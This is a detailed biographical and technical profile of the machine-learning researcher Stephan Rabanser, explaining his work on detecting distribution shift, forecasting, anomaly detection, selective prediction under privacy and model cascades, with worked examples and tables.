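# Stephan Rabanser: career and research from Munich and Amazon to Toronto and Princeton

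## Studies in Munich and forecasting research at Amazon

Stephan Rabanser is a machine-learning researcher who studies how a system can recognise that one of its answers is likely to be wrong, and what should happen then. He earned two degrees in informatics at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and interned at Amazon several times. He joined the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, in September 2020, according to the dates in The Org's *Stephan Rabanser*. He completed a doctorate at the University of Toronto in 2025 under the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot. During the doctorate he spent the summer of 2023 at the University of Cambridge, according to his thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), and he became a student researcher at Google in August 2024. Since September 2025 he has been a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton's Center for Information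 Technology Policy.

### Confidence, abstention and distribution shift

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. It usually gives each answer a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. In selective prediction, the model abstains on inputs where it is likely to err, so that a person or another system decides. Coverage is the share of inputs that still get an answer. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right, and 7 of its 10 errors are among the 20 cases with the lowest confidence scores. If it abstains on those 20, coverage falls to 80% and accuracy rises to 96.25% (77 of 80), but 13 of the 20 withheld answers were correct.

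Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, 20 abstentions would remove about 2 of the 10 errors and accuracy would stay at 90%. With perfect separation, the 20 abstentions would include all 10 errors, and the model would get all 80 remaining answers right.

A model is well calibrated, by contrast, when its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the invented model had given all 100 answers 90% confidence, its calibration would be perfect, but its scores would be useless for choosing where to abstain. Halving every original score would ruin the calibration but leave the same 20 cases ranked last.

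These figures hold only for data similar to the data they were measured on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model that reaches 96.25% on scans from one hospital may do much worse on scans from another hospital's machines, and its confidence scores may not fall accordingly.

### Munich and Carnegie Mellon

According to the biography in *Living with Uncertainty*, Princeton University's announcement of a February 2026 talk, Rabanser has a B.Sc. and an M.Sc. in informatics from TUM. The Center for Digital Technology and Management, which TUM runs jointly with the University of Munich, also awarded him an honours degree in technology management. The biography also lists research visits to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon University and Cambridge.

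His published work from TUM's informatics department has little to do with reliability. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (Rabanser, Shchur and Günnemann, 2017) surveys existing methods for finding hidden structure in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions, and proposes no new method. Adding a dimension to a matrix, which is a two-dimensional tensor, can make its hidden structure identifiable. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman supposed that a table of students' test scores, M, splits into a table A of each student's two underlying abilities and a table B of what each test demands, with M = ABᵀ. But for any invertible matrix R, the tables AR and BR⁻ᵀ reproduce M equally well, so the real abilities cannot be identified from the scores alone. A third dimension, such as the same tests repeated over several years,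 usually removes the ambiguity, because each year's table must combine the same components in different proportions.

Rabanser's time as a visiting research scholar at Carnegie Mellon led to the paper that started his research on reliability. He wrote it with Stephan Günnemann of TUM and Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon, who later sat on his doctoral committee. The paper was first released in October 2018 and appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2019.

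### Detecting that the data have changed

A classifier that receives the wrong kind of input still returns an answer, whereas ordinary software often stops or prints a warning. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton asked how few new examples are needed to detect that the data have changed, before anyone has labelled those examples with the correct answers.

Their procedure compares a batch of held-out examples from the original data with a batch of examples encountered in use. General-purpose tests for whether two samples come from the same distribution lose power as the number of dimensions grows, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. The procedure therefore starts by reducing each example to a short list of numbers. The researchers compared several ways to do this, including standard linear compression, random projection, and autoencoders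 (neural networks that compress an input into a short code). They also used the outputs of the classifier itself, which for a model with ten categories are ten confidence scores per image.

A two-sample test then compares the shortened lists from the two batches. In one variant, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test runs on each of the ten numbers separately. It plots the share of examples in each batch that fall below every possible value, and takes the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so the procedure uses the Bonferroni correction. At a significance level of 0.05, it declares a shift only if the smallest of the ten p-values is below 0.05/10, or 0.005. The other variant, maximum mean discrepancy, is a single test over all dimensions. It compares how similar examples are within each batch with how similar they are across the two.

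The main experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten categories. The researchers altered the test data by adding noise at three strengths; rotating, moving and enlarging images; removing examples of one category; and making adversarial images, which have tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. Some trials combined two alterations. Each change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant examples, and the procedure was tested on samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

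Testing the classifier's confidence scores one by one worked best overall. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that four of the methods detected.

| Shortened form and test | 10 examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence scores, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, single joint test | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
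| Second classifier trained to tell old data from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

This was convenient, since anyone who already has a classifier has the detector too. It was also somewhat unexpected, because Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alex Smola had justified using classifier outputs for only one case, in which the proportions of the categories change and nothing else does. In the new experiments, the method also worked well outside that case.

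The method needed more examples to detect smaller shifts. Using the confidence scores, it detected large shifts more than half the time with 20 examples, medium shifts with about 500 and small ones with 10,000. When only a tenth of the images had changed, it needed 1,000 examples to detect the shift more than half the time. Results varied widely between individual shifts. A batch containing only zeros, some of them also rotated and moved, was detected in every run with 20 or more examples, while weak noise was detected in just 10% of runs and medium noise in 37%, even with 10,000 examples. A test at this significance level may raise a false alarm in up to 5% of runs, so 10% is close to no detection. Each figure for a single shift comes from about 30 runs (five random splits, three proportions and two datasets), which is enough to tell easy cases from hard ones but not to separate close ones.

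Many shifts do no harm, and frequent alarms about them would annoy users. Rabanser and colleagues therefore proposed a way to check a shift's severity. A second classifier learns to tell old data from new, a person labels the examples it most confidently assigns to the new data, and the original model's accuracy on those examples indicates how harmful the shift is. In their trials, the check separated harmful from harmless shifts with labels for 0.1 to 1 percent of the examples. In one trial, the old data showed objects photographed from one side and the new data showed them from the other. The test detected the shift, but the model's accuracy did not suffer. The procedure also detected a harmless shift between MNIST's training and test images, a split that researchers had treated as random. The sixes lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open in the test set.

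The authors acknowledged that the test cannot distinguish between two distributions that produce the same confidence scores, though they thought this unlikely unless an adversary arranges it. They also noted that the method judges a batch and cannot identify whether any single input is unusual, so it cannot by itself determine when a model should abstain. They left text, graphs, and streams of data in which each observation depends on the one before to later research.

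The experiments used image classifiers with a fixed list of categories, an earlier generation of models, but the question of how severe a data shift is has outlasted them. Rabanser's page at CleverHans, Papernot's research group, lists a 2025 paper on evaluating models in deployment, with Angéline Pouget as first author. In his thesis that year, Rabanser still listed deciding whether a model suits shifted data as future work.

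### Forecasting at Amazon

Rabanser did four internships with the forecasting team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, one of them during his doctorate. In his thesis, he names Tim Januschowski and Jan Gasthaus as his managers and calls the deployment problems he met there "crucial stepping stones" to the doctorate. Januschowski's forecasting work at Amazon ranged from product demand to server capacity, according to AWS's *Tim Januschowski*. According to The Org, Rabanser's AWS internships covered anomaly detection, neural forecasting and data compression, and a software-engineering internship at Amazon dealt with uncertainty and the reporting of business metrics. *Failing Loudly* and a forecasting study from May 2020 both give his address at AWS AI Labs.

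A modern forecasting network learns from the sales histories of thousands of a company's products together. One book may sell ten copies a day and another ten thousand, so the numbers need a common scale before they enter the network, and the forecasts need converting back afterwards. Researchers usually choose how to do this by habit. *The Effectiveness of Discretization in Forecasting* (Rabanser, Januschowski and colleagues, 2020) compares methods for both steps, focusing mainly on discretization, or binning, which replaces each number with the label of the interval it falls into.

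In the version that worked best, the program first divides each series by its average absolute value. It then splits the scaled values from the whole collection into one shared set of 1,024 intervals, each holding roughly the same number of observations. The network receives interval labels instead of numbers and returns a probability for each possible label. To make a forecast, the program draws labels from those probabilities and turns each one back into a typical value for its interval. The result is a range of possible futures with their probabilities, which a buyer needs when deciding how much stock to hold.

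It is odd that this helps, because treating sales figures as labels discards their order. The network is not given the information that interval 500 is next to interval 501, and training penalizes a near miss as much as a large error. The authors called the result "curious" and did not claim to explain it.

They tested three networks on nine collections of time series, six from the M4 forecasting competition and three covering electricity use, road traffic and Wikipedia page views. They ran each configuration ten times. Their main score, weighted quantile loss, measures error across the predicted distribution at nine levels from 10% to 90%. At the 90% level, for example, an outcome above the forecast adds nine times as much to the loss as one equally far below.

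WaveNet, a network first built for speech synthesis, gained most from binning. With binned inputs and outputs, it beat nearly every other combination on every dataset except the yearly M4 data. On the hourly M4 data, a plain two-layer network outperformed WaveNet when both produced ordinary numerical outputs, but WaveNet with binning outperformed the plain network. For these models, the choice of representation could matter as much as the choice of network. The hourly comparison deserves less weight, however, because the same data was also used for tuning.

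Using more intervals for the output steadily improved results, while a surprisingly small number was enough for the input. This suggests that the networks relied mostly on the coarse shape of the past data.

DeepAR, a recurrent network that Amazon offered to its cloud customers, worked well with binned inputs, but binned outputs made it substantially worse, for reasons the authors could not identify. The plain network showed no meaningful gain from binning. The claim in the paper's summary that binning "almost always improves performance" is therefore broader than its detailed results, which show a large benefit mostly for one of three architectures. Rabanser and colleagues accepted that firm conclusions about any class of model would require more thorough tuning.

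They ended by asking whether binning, which turns numbers into symbols, would let models from other fields, such as language processing, forecast well with little modification. Amazon's later Chronos models take that approach. Amazon Science's *Introducing Chronos-2* links to an account of them as a way of tokenizing time series and "treating it like a language", and reports that the first Chronos models had been downloaded over 600 million times.

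The experiments ran in GluonTS, Amazon's open-source library for building and testing forecasting models, which the authors extended so that users could freely choose input and output representations. Rabanser had a small part in the library itself. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 8 of 1,481 recorded code changes under his name. *GluonTS* (2019), the paper by Alexandrov, Benidis and colleagues that introduced the library, does not list him among its thirteen authors.

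### Telling a fault from the weather

The last of the Amazon studies, *Intrinsic Anomaly Detection for Multi-Variate Time Series* (Rabanser, Januschowski and colleagues, 2022), returned to the problem of detecting change, this time in streams of measurements. It starts from the example of a wind turbine, whose internal temperature normally rises on a hot day. If the temperature rises and the weather does not explain it, a part may be failing. An ordinary anomaly detector registers an unusual reading in both cases. Rabanser and Januschowski contributed equally to the paper, and Papernot is also a co-author. Rabanser did his share while at Amazon, but by publication he was in Toronto and Januschowski had moved to the retailer Zalando.

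Let x be the environment, y the state of the machine, and h the normal relation between them, so that y = h(x) + ε, where ε is a small error. An extrinsic anomaly is an unusual x, such as a storm, with the relation intact. An intrinsic anomaly is a break in the relation, meaning that the residual y − h(x) exceeds a set threshold. In practice, nobody knows h, and labelled failures are too rare to learn from directly.

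The proposed method trains a network to turn each stretch of measurements into an embedding, a point in an abstract space where similar stretches lie close together. It creates artificial faults by pairing the machine's readings from one period with the weather from another, and trains the network to place these away from genuine pairs. It also trains a second network to predict the weather from the embedding, and trains the first to make those predictions fail, so that the embedding should contain information only about the machine.

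The authors tested it on four datasets: simple artificial signals, a simulated pendulum, a cloud application with faults they injected, and real data from four turbines of the utility Energias de Portugal. The scores below are AUROC values, which give the probability that a randomly chosen faulty stretch ranks as more suspicious than a normal one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Method | Artificial | Pendulum | Cloud application | Turbines |
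|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.587 | 0.756 |
| Embedding without either pressure to separate machine from weather | 0.512 | 0.969 | 0.535 | 0.632 |
| Estimate h, then embed the residual | 1.000 | 0.951 | 0.532 | 0.725 |
| Estimate h, then apply a threshold to the residual | 1.000 | 0.510 | 0.619 | 0.845 |

The simplest method, a threshold on the residual, performed best on the turbines and the cloud application, the two datasets closest to practice. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the machines responding to their surroundings almost immediately, as the threshold method assumes. The pendulum responds with a delay, and the threshold did no better than chance on it. The full method never dropped to chance level on a problem that another method could solve, but its largest lead over the best simpler alternative was 0.011, on the pendulum. No method did much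 better than chance on the cloud application.

A different test on the artificial signals better supports the added complexity. Methods had to classify stretches of signal as normal, extrinsic or intrinsic. The full method scored 0.89 on the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms, compared with 0.74 for the plain embedding and 0.59 and 0.64 for the two methods that embed the residual. Those two methods subtract the expected effect of the weather, which also removes the evidence that the weather was unusual.

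The turbine scores need particular caution because that collection has only 43 labelled anomalies, and the authors found some of the labels inconsistent. They used the embedding to check the labels. One stretch was labelled normal, but its three nearest neighbours in the embedding were all labelled faulty and its own readings looked abnormal in two places, so the label was probably wrong.

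## The Toronto doctorate: classifiers that know when to abstain

The test in *Failing Loudly* works on batches, so it cannot identify which individual answers a model should withhold. Rabanser spent most of his doctorate on that problem and finished his thesis in August 2025.

His supervisor, Nicolas Papernot, is an associate professor at Toronto in computer science, electrical and computer engineering, and law. Papernot also co-directs the research program of the Canadian AI Safety Institute at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, according to CleverHans. Rabanser co-authored papers in Papernot's group that reflect its interest in security and privacy. One, led by Olive Franzese in 2023, presents a way for several parties to train a shared model without trusting a central server or one another. Another, led by Adam Dziedzic in 2022, uses similarities between a network's internal representations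 to test whether a single input is unlike the training data.

In the thesis, Rabanser argues that developers can infer a model's uncertainty from how its predictions changed during training, without redesigning the model or altering how it learns. The four research chapters, which all draw on joint papers, present the method, test it on models that protect personal data, analyse why selective prediction falls short of perfection, and address operators who abuse abstention.

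### Predictions that change late in training

A neural network learns in many small steps, and developers commonly save copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way. Most earlier methods for selective prediction changed the network or its training instead of using these copies. SelectiveNet adds a part that learns when to abstain, and Deep Gamblers adds "abstain" as an extra category. Applying such methods to a model already in use means retraining it, which an organisation may be unable to afford, or may be unable to do because it no longer has access to the data.

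Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, proposed a method that needs only the checkpoints. Each checkpoint labels the new input, and the system counts how often those labels differ from the final model's, giving more weight to late differences. The thesis version of the score is:

g(x) = Σ (t/T)ᵏ · aₜ(x), summed over t = 1 to T

Here T is the number of checkpoints, the last of which is the final model. The term aₜ is 1 if checkpoint t and the final model give different labels and 0 if they agree. A larger k makes early differences count for less. The system abstains when g exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets to get the desired coverage.

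Take two invented photographs, five checkpoints and k = 2:

| Checkpoint | Weight | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | dog | cat |
| 2 | 0.16 | dog | dog |
| 3 | 0.36 | cat | cat |
| 4 | 0.64 | cat | dog |
| 5 (final) | 1.00 | cat | cat |
| **Score g** | | **0.20** | **0.80** |

For both A and B, the final label is "cat" and two checkpoints disagree with it. But A's label settled early, while B's was still changing just before the end. With a threshold of 0.5, the system answers "cat" for A and abstains on B.

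Earlier research had found that networks learn easy training examples sooner than hard ones, and Rabanser and his co-authors expected the same pattern in new inputs. Anvith Thudi, a fellow member of the group, contributed a second argument from research on "forging", which shows that training on different data can produce the same model. If an input could have been part of the training data, the model probably gets it right, which Rabanser and colleagues summarise as "optimized = correct (often)". Few training examples still change their predicted label late in training, so an input that does is unlikely to resemble them.

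Rabanser and his co-authors first used this argument to develop a score based only on the time of the last disagreement. That time varied a lot between training runs, so they switched to the weighted sum. They offered no formal guarantee for either score.

The thesis reports tests on four collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, its 100-category counterpart CIFAR-100, Food101 (dishes) and StanfordCars (car models). The rival methods include self-adaptive training, which uses a running average of the network's predictions to train it when to abstain, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at 80% coverage.

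| Method | Training runs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Food101 | StanfordCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention (100% coverage) | 1 | 92.9 | 75.1 | 81.1 | 77.6 |
| Classifier's confidence score | 1 | 98.1 | 82.1 | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| Self-adaptive training | 1 | 98.1 | 82.9 | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| Training dynamics | 1 | 98.4 | 84.6 | 89.9 | 89.3 |
| Ensemble | 10 | 98.7 | 84.7 | 90.3 | 88.7 |
| Ensemble with training dynamics | 10 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 91.3 | 89.7 |

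At this coverage, training dynamics beat the other methods that need a single training run and came close to the ensemble with about a tenth of the training. Rabanser stopped training the better models early so that every method had the same accuracy at full coverage. This isolates how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones, but it leaves out a strength of ensembles, which often get more answers right overall.

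An appendix gives the probability that each method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. The ensemble scored higher than training dynamics on CIFAR-100 (0.880 against 0.872), the two were level on CIFAR-10, and training dynamics scored higher on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers (0.932 against 0.912).

The method saves no storage or computation when the model is in use, because the system has to store every checkpoint it uses and run each one on every input. The listed settings for the two CIFAR datasets have 1,600 checkpoints. Rabanser found that 25 to 50 gave good results at all levels of coverage, and that 10 were enough if the model abstained on no more than 30% to 50% of inputs. With 10 checkpoints, the method needs as much storage and computation as the ten-network ensemble. Combining the two methods, with 10 checkpoints for each of the ten networks, requires storing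 and running 100 networks.

The same idea works for numerical predictions if aₜ is the distance between a checkpoint's prediction and the final one. In tests on house prices, concrete strength and the toxicity of chemicals to fish, the method did about as well as an ensemble, and better at low coverage. Forecasting tests with Amazon's GluonTS library and DeepAR network had a similar result.

The formula also fails when every checkpoint gives an input the same wrong label, because the input's score is then zero and the system answers with full confidence. The thesis mentions a related weakness, which is that very large networks or aggressive training schedules can produce almost identical checkpoints. Networks in an ensemble start from different random values and are more likely to arrive at different solutions.

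### Abstention under differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much changing one person's record in the training data can alter the probability of any training outcome. The parameter ε sets the limit. Apart from a small allowance for failure, the change can make no outcome more than e^ε times as likely, a factor of about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 1,100 for ε = 7. The standard training algorithm meets the guarantee by limiting how much each example can influence a training step and then adding random noise, which usually lowers accuracy.

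*Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* examines whether abstention can recover that accuracy. Rabanser wrote it with Thudi, Abhradeep Thakurta, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Papernot, and it appeared at NeurIPS 2023, according to CleverHans.

A small experiment in the paper illustrates why privacy harms confidence scores as well as accuracy. The training data had 1,000 points of one class and a single, distant point of another. Without privacy, the model bent its decision boundary to classify the lone point correctly. Privacy limits the influence of any single point, so the models trained at ε = 7, 3 and 1 all misclassified it. These models were equally accurate, but those with stricter privacy were more confident in the wrong answer. A system that abstains when confidence is low would therefore miss this error.

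Privacy also changes which methods are practical. Every model trained on the same data reveals a little more about it, so the members of an ensemble have to share one privacy budget. With five members and an overall ε of 1, each must train at an ε of roughly 1/√5, or 0.45, which requires more noise. The training-dynamics method doesn't have to split the budget, because the privacy guarantee for a single run already covers its checkpoints.

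Rabanser and his coauthors measured how far a private model's coverage must fall for its accuracy to match that of a non-private model at full coverage. The table shows the remaining coverage.

| Dataset | Training dynamics, ε = 7 | Training dynamics, ε = 3 | Training dynamics, ε = 1 | Confidence score, ε = 1 | Ensemble, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 86% | 84% | 73% | 65% | 61% |
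| SVHN (house numbers) | 78% | 72% | 59% | 49% | 22% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 93% | 83% | 30% | 13% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 20% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Training dynamics performed best overall, and its lead was largest under strict privacy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 7, however, the ordinary confidence score kept 29% coverage, compared with 26% for training dynamics. The loss of coverage also varied widely between datasets. Losing a quarter of the answers may be acceptable for clothing images, but a CIFAR-10 model that answers only 4% of inputs has little use.

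### How far a model is from perfect ordering

Private models were hard to compare fairly because a model with higher overall accuracy looks better at every level of coverage, even if it is no better at telling its correct predictions from its wrong ones. Stopping the more accurate models early to match accuracy would not help, because shorter training also uses less of the privacy budget. Rabanser and his co-authors compared each model with the best result possible at its own accuracy.

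If a model gets a share *a* of all inputs right, perfect ordering would make it accept all its correct answers before any wrong one. Its accuracy would be 100% up to coverage *a*, and *a*/*c* at any higher coverage *c*. In the earlier example of 100 cases with 90 correct, the model reached 96.25% accuracy at 80% coverage, where the limit is 100%. The area between the ideal and actual accuracy curves, over all levels of coverage, measures the shortfall. For training dynamics on CIFAR-10, this area grew from 0.009 without privacy to 0.152 at ε = 1, and for the ensemble from 0.007 to 0.222.

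Those figures exaggerate the loss of discrimination, because the area also depends on accuracy. A model with accuracy *a* that abstains at random is equally accurate at every coverage, so its area is −*a* ln *a*. That is 0.07 at 93% accuracy and 0.35 at 50%. Part of the increase under privacy may therefore come from lower accuracy alone.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) identify five sources of the shortfall. Rabanser did the work in Toronto but had moved to Princeton by the time the paper came out in October 2025.

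| Source of the gap | What goes wrong | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The input does not settle the right answer | Additional or repeated labels |
| Limited capacity | The model is too simple for the task | A larger model, or training on a stronger model's outputs |
| Ranking | Some wrong answers have higher scores than correct ones | Ensembles, or a component that learns to predict errors |
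| Small samples | Accuracy and thresholds are imprecise | More validation data |
| Training and deployment | Training stops short of the best solution, or the data shift | Training that prepares for shifts |

The paper also states a theorem that the gap is at most the sum of the five terms, but the printed version needs a correction. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for an unpredictable 20% of inputs, and a model always answers "yes". At 20% coverage, the limit is 100% and the model's accuracy is 20%, a gap of 80 points. The paper's formulas give 20 points for noise and none for capacity or ranking. With unlimited test data and no shift, the other two terms are also zero, so the sum is only 20. The error is in the capacity term, which compares the model's chance of being right with the probability of "yes" instead of the probability of the best answer, here "no". Using the probability of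 the best answer raises the capacity term to 60 points and the sum to 80.

Even in corrected form, the noise and capacity terms add up to the model's error rate on the inputs it accepts, which is at least as large as the gap. The theorem is therefore useful as a list of causes but not for dividing a measured gap among them. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact and that it is difficult to attribute the gap to any one of them.

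Their experiments give better evidence on whether calibration helps in practice. Many calibration methods correct the scores without changing the ranking of the inputs, so they cannot change accuracy at a given coverage.

The most common method, temperature scaling, is a partial exception. It divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Suppose one input has probabilities of 52% and 48% for two labels, while another has 48% for one label and 13% for each of four others. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The top scores become 54% and 77%, so the second input now has the higher one.

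Such swaps made little difference in practice. With a small network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.142 to 0.008, but the area of the gap fell only from 0.086 to 0.085. An ensemble of five networks reduced the area to 0.065. The comparison did not include training dynamics.

Rabanser's position on calibration shifted slightly between the thesis and the paper. In the thesis, he wrote that temperature scaling had a negligible effect on the accuracy–coverage curve, and he listed certain binning and vector-scaling methods among the ways to improve the ranking. In the October paper, he and Papernot accepted that temperature scaling can bring small improvements. They advised against histogram binning, because it gives many inputs the same score, and against vector scaling, because another team had found that it worsened discrimination.

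A short appendix extends the analysis to language models, testing two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the area was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter one. The authors take this as evidence that greater capacity narrows the gap. But the larger model was also more accurate (74.5% against 59.6%), and random abstention would have left areas of 0.31 for the smaller model and 0.22 for the larger. Each model's area is a little over a third of its random value, so the larger one made fewer errors but was no better at ranking them.

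Distribution shift also widened the gap. Accuracy after abstention fell further below the limit as CIFAR-10 images were corrupted more severely, and when a cancer detector was tested on tissue images from a different hospital. Abstention therefore became less effective under the conditions where users would most need it.

### What happens to the withheld cases

These figures describe only the inputs that a model answers. Someone still has to handle the rest, and that person may make the errors the model avoided by abstaining.

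The thesis approaches this by weighing errors against abstentions, using a rule that the computer scientist C. K. Chow published in 1957. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of *r*. If the model is right with probability *p*, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so it should answer only if *p* is at least 1 − *r*. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 90%.

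This answers the objection only if *r* includes the reviewer's mistakes as well as their time. In the example of 100 cases, a reviewer who gets 18 of the 20 withheld cases right reduces total errors from 10 to 5, while one who gets 13 right leaves the total at 10. Rabanser concedes that such costs are hard to specify, and writes that uncertainty matters most when there are "viable alternatives", such as a person or a more accurate model. None of the three studies had people handle the withheld inputs, so they don't show whether total errors would fall.

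If a scan is too noisy to support a diagnosis, a doctor reviewing only that scan may do no better than the model. Rabanser accepts that selective prediction does not address how to reduce uncertainty, and proposes that future systems ask questions, consult sensors or search for information before they abstain.

Earlier research had found that both differential privacy and abstention can disadvantage minority groups, but the privacy study did not examine fairness beyond unequal class sizes. A dishonest lender could also label unwanted applicants "uncertain" and send them into a long review instead of openly refusing them. *Confidential Guardian*, the basis of the last research chapter, addresses that abuse.

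## The Google internship and work on deployed models

As an intern at Google Research in Zurich, Rabanser worked on model cascades, in which a small model passes the cases it does not answer to a larger one. The internship began in August 2024. The Org gives no end date, but the first version of the resulting paper is dated 27 February 2025. In his thesis, Rabanser thanks his managers in Zurich, Nathalie Rauschmayr and Ace Kulshrestha, as well as David Krueger, who hosted his visit to Cambridge. His Princeton University biography gives no date or host for his visit to MIT.

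### Training a small model to defer

In a cascade, every request goes first to a small, cheap model, which answers if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the request to a large model. If the small model costs a fifth as much to run as the large one, a request it answers costs 0.2 times as much as sending it straight to the large model, and a request it passes on costs 1.2 times as much. The cascade therefore saves money only if the small model passes on less than 80% of requests. Passing on a request that the small model would have answered correctly adds cost without improving accuracy.

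*I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) proposed a loss function called Gatekeeper to improve these decisions. A loss function is the quantity that training tries to reduce. All of Rabanser's co-authors worked at Google. Rabanser and colleagues later presented the work as a poster, *Gatekeeper*, at a workshop on running large models on small devices, part of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

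Gatekeeper is a second round of training for a small model that has already learned its task. Its loss has two parts:

L = α · L_correct + (1 − α) · L_wrong

L_correct covers the examples the model currently gets right, and it falls as the model becomes more confident in those answers. L_wrong covers the examples the model gets wrong, and it falls as the model spreads its probability more evenly over all categories. For example, a model with four categories might give one of them 70% and the others 10% each. If the 70% answer is right, the loss before weighting is −ln 0.7, or 0.36, and training pushes the 70% higher. If it is wrong, the loss before weighting is 0.45 and reaches zero only when every category is at 25%. Examples can move between the two terms during training.

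L_wrong trains the model to be less confident in its wrong answers, but not to correct them. With a low weight α, training concentrates on this term, and the model partly "unlearns" the harder cases. With a high α, the model keeps its accuracy but gets little better at deciding when to defer.

The researchers tested the method on three types of model. For models that produce text, they applied the loss to each token (a word or part of a word) and based deferral on the average uncertainty over the whole answer.

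| Type | Small model | Large model | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Small custom network or MobileNet V3 Small | ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food-101, TinyImageNet |
| Language models | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Gemma, 7 billion | Science questions (ARC), MMLU, mathematical word problems |
| Vision-language models | PaliGemma, 1 billion | PaliGemma, 7 billion | Questions about images and diagrams, captions |

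Their main score measures how much of the possible benefit from deferral a cascade achieves. Suppose the small model gets 80 of 100 requests right, and the large one gets 95 right, including those 80. Passing on 20 requests at random raises accuracy to 83% on average, while passing on the 20 errors raises it to 95%. A cascade that reaches 92% gains 9 of the 12 points between random and ideal deferral, or 75%. The score makes this comparison over all rates of deferral, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning ideal.

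Gatekeeper improved the small model's score by a factor of 2 on TinyImageNet, 7 on the easier ARC questions and 10 on the harder ones. Since the score cannot exceed 1, a tenfold improvement means that the model scored at most 0.1 without Gatekeeper. The large factors for ARC therefore partly reflect how poor the original confidence scores were. For CIFAR-100, the paper gives a factor of 0.72, which probably means a 72% improvement, since a factor below 1 would be a decline and the paper reports better deferral on its image tasks.

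A better score does not guarantee a better cascade, because the score is relative to the small model's own accuracy. Suppose that tuning lowers the small model's accuracy from 80% to 70%. Even if it would have answered all 20 of the requests it passes on incorrectly, the cascade reaches only about 87%, compared with 92% for the imperfect cascade above. This matters in practice because deferral in the experiments was best at low values of α, where the small model's accuracy fell. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a useful cascade has to balance deferral quality with the small model's accuracy.

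They also tried instructing the language model to express low confidence, or to answer "N", when it was uncertain. Neither instruction reliably improved deferral. Apart from these prompts, they compared Gatekeeper mainly with an untuned model, so the results do not show whether Gatekeeper beats other ways of training a model to defer. A Gemini model judged the captions, and the authors acknowledge that it can make mistakes.

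Most research on cascades has used clean data similar to the training data. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) uses Gatekeeper as its test case and treats it as an open question whether the improvement in confidence scores persists when inputs are corrupted.

### Checking accuracy without labels

An operator who suspects that a model's accuracy has fallen would normally check a sample of its answers against correct labels. In medicine or credit, those labels may take years to arrive or never exist. The test in *Failing Loudly* can detect a change in the data without labels, but it needs some to determine whether the change is harmful.

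*Suitability Filter* (Pouget et al., 2025) tries to answer that second question without labels from the new data. Angéline Pouget of ETH Zurich led the work as an intern at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, with Mohammad Yaghini, Rabanser and Papernot as co-authors. ICML 2025 selected the paper for an oral presentation.

The filter first trains a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to estimate the probability that each of the classifier's answers is right. The regression uses twelve features of the classifier's output, such as the highest confidence score and the gap between the top two scores, and learns from labelled examples of the original kind of data. The filter then applies the regression to a separate test set and to the new, unlabelled data. The average probability for each set estimates the classifier's accuracy on that set.

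A statistical test then compares the two averages. *Failing Loudly* assumed that nothing had changed until the evidence showed otherwise, so a test on a small sample could easily miss a shift. In the suitability filter, the default assumption is instead that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. The filter returns "suitable" only if the data give enough evidence against that assumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

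Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and estimated accuracy is 90% on the old data and 88% on the new. If the true drop could be as large as 4 points given the statistical uncertainty, the result is "inconclusive". With more examples, the upper limit might shrink to 2.5 points, and the result would be "suitable".

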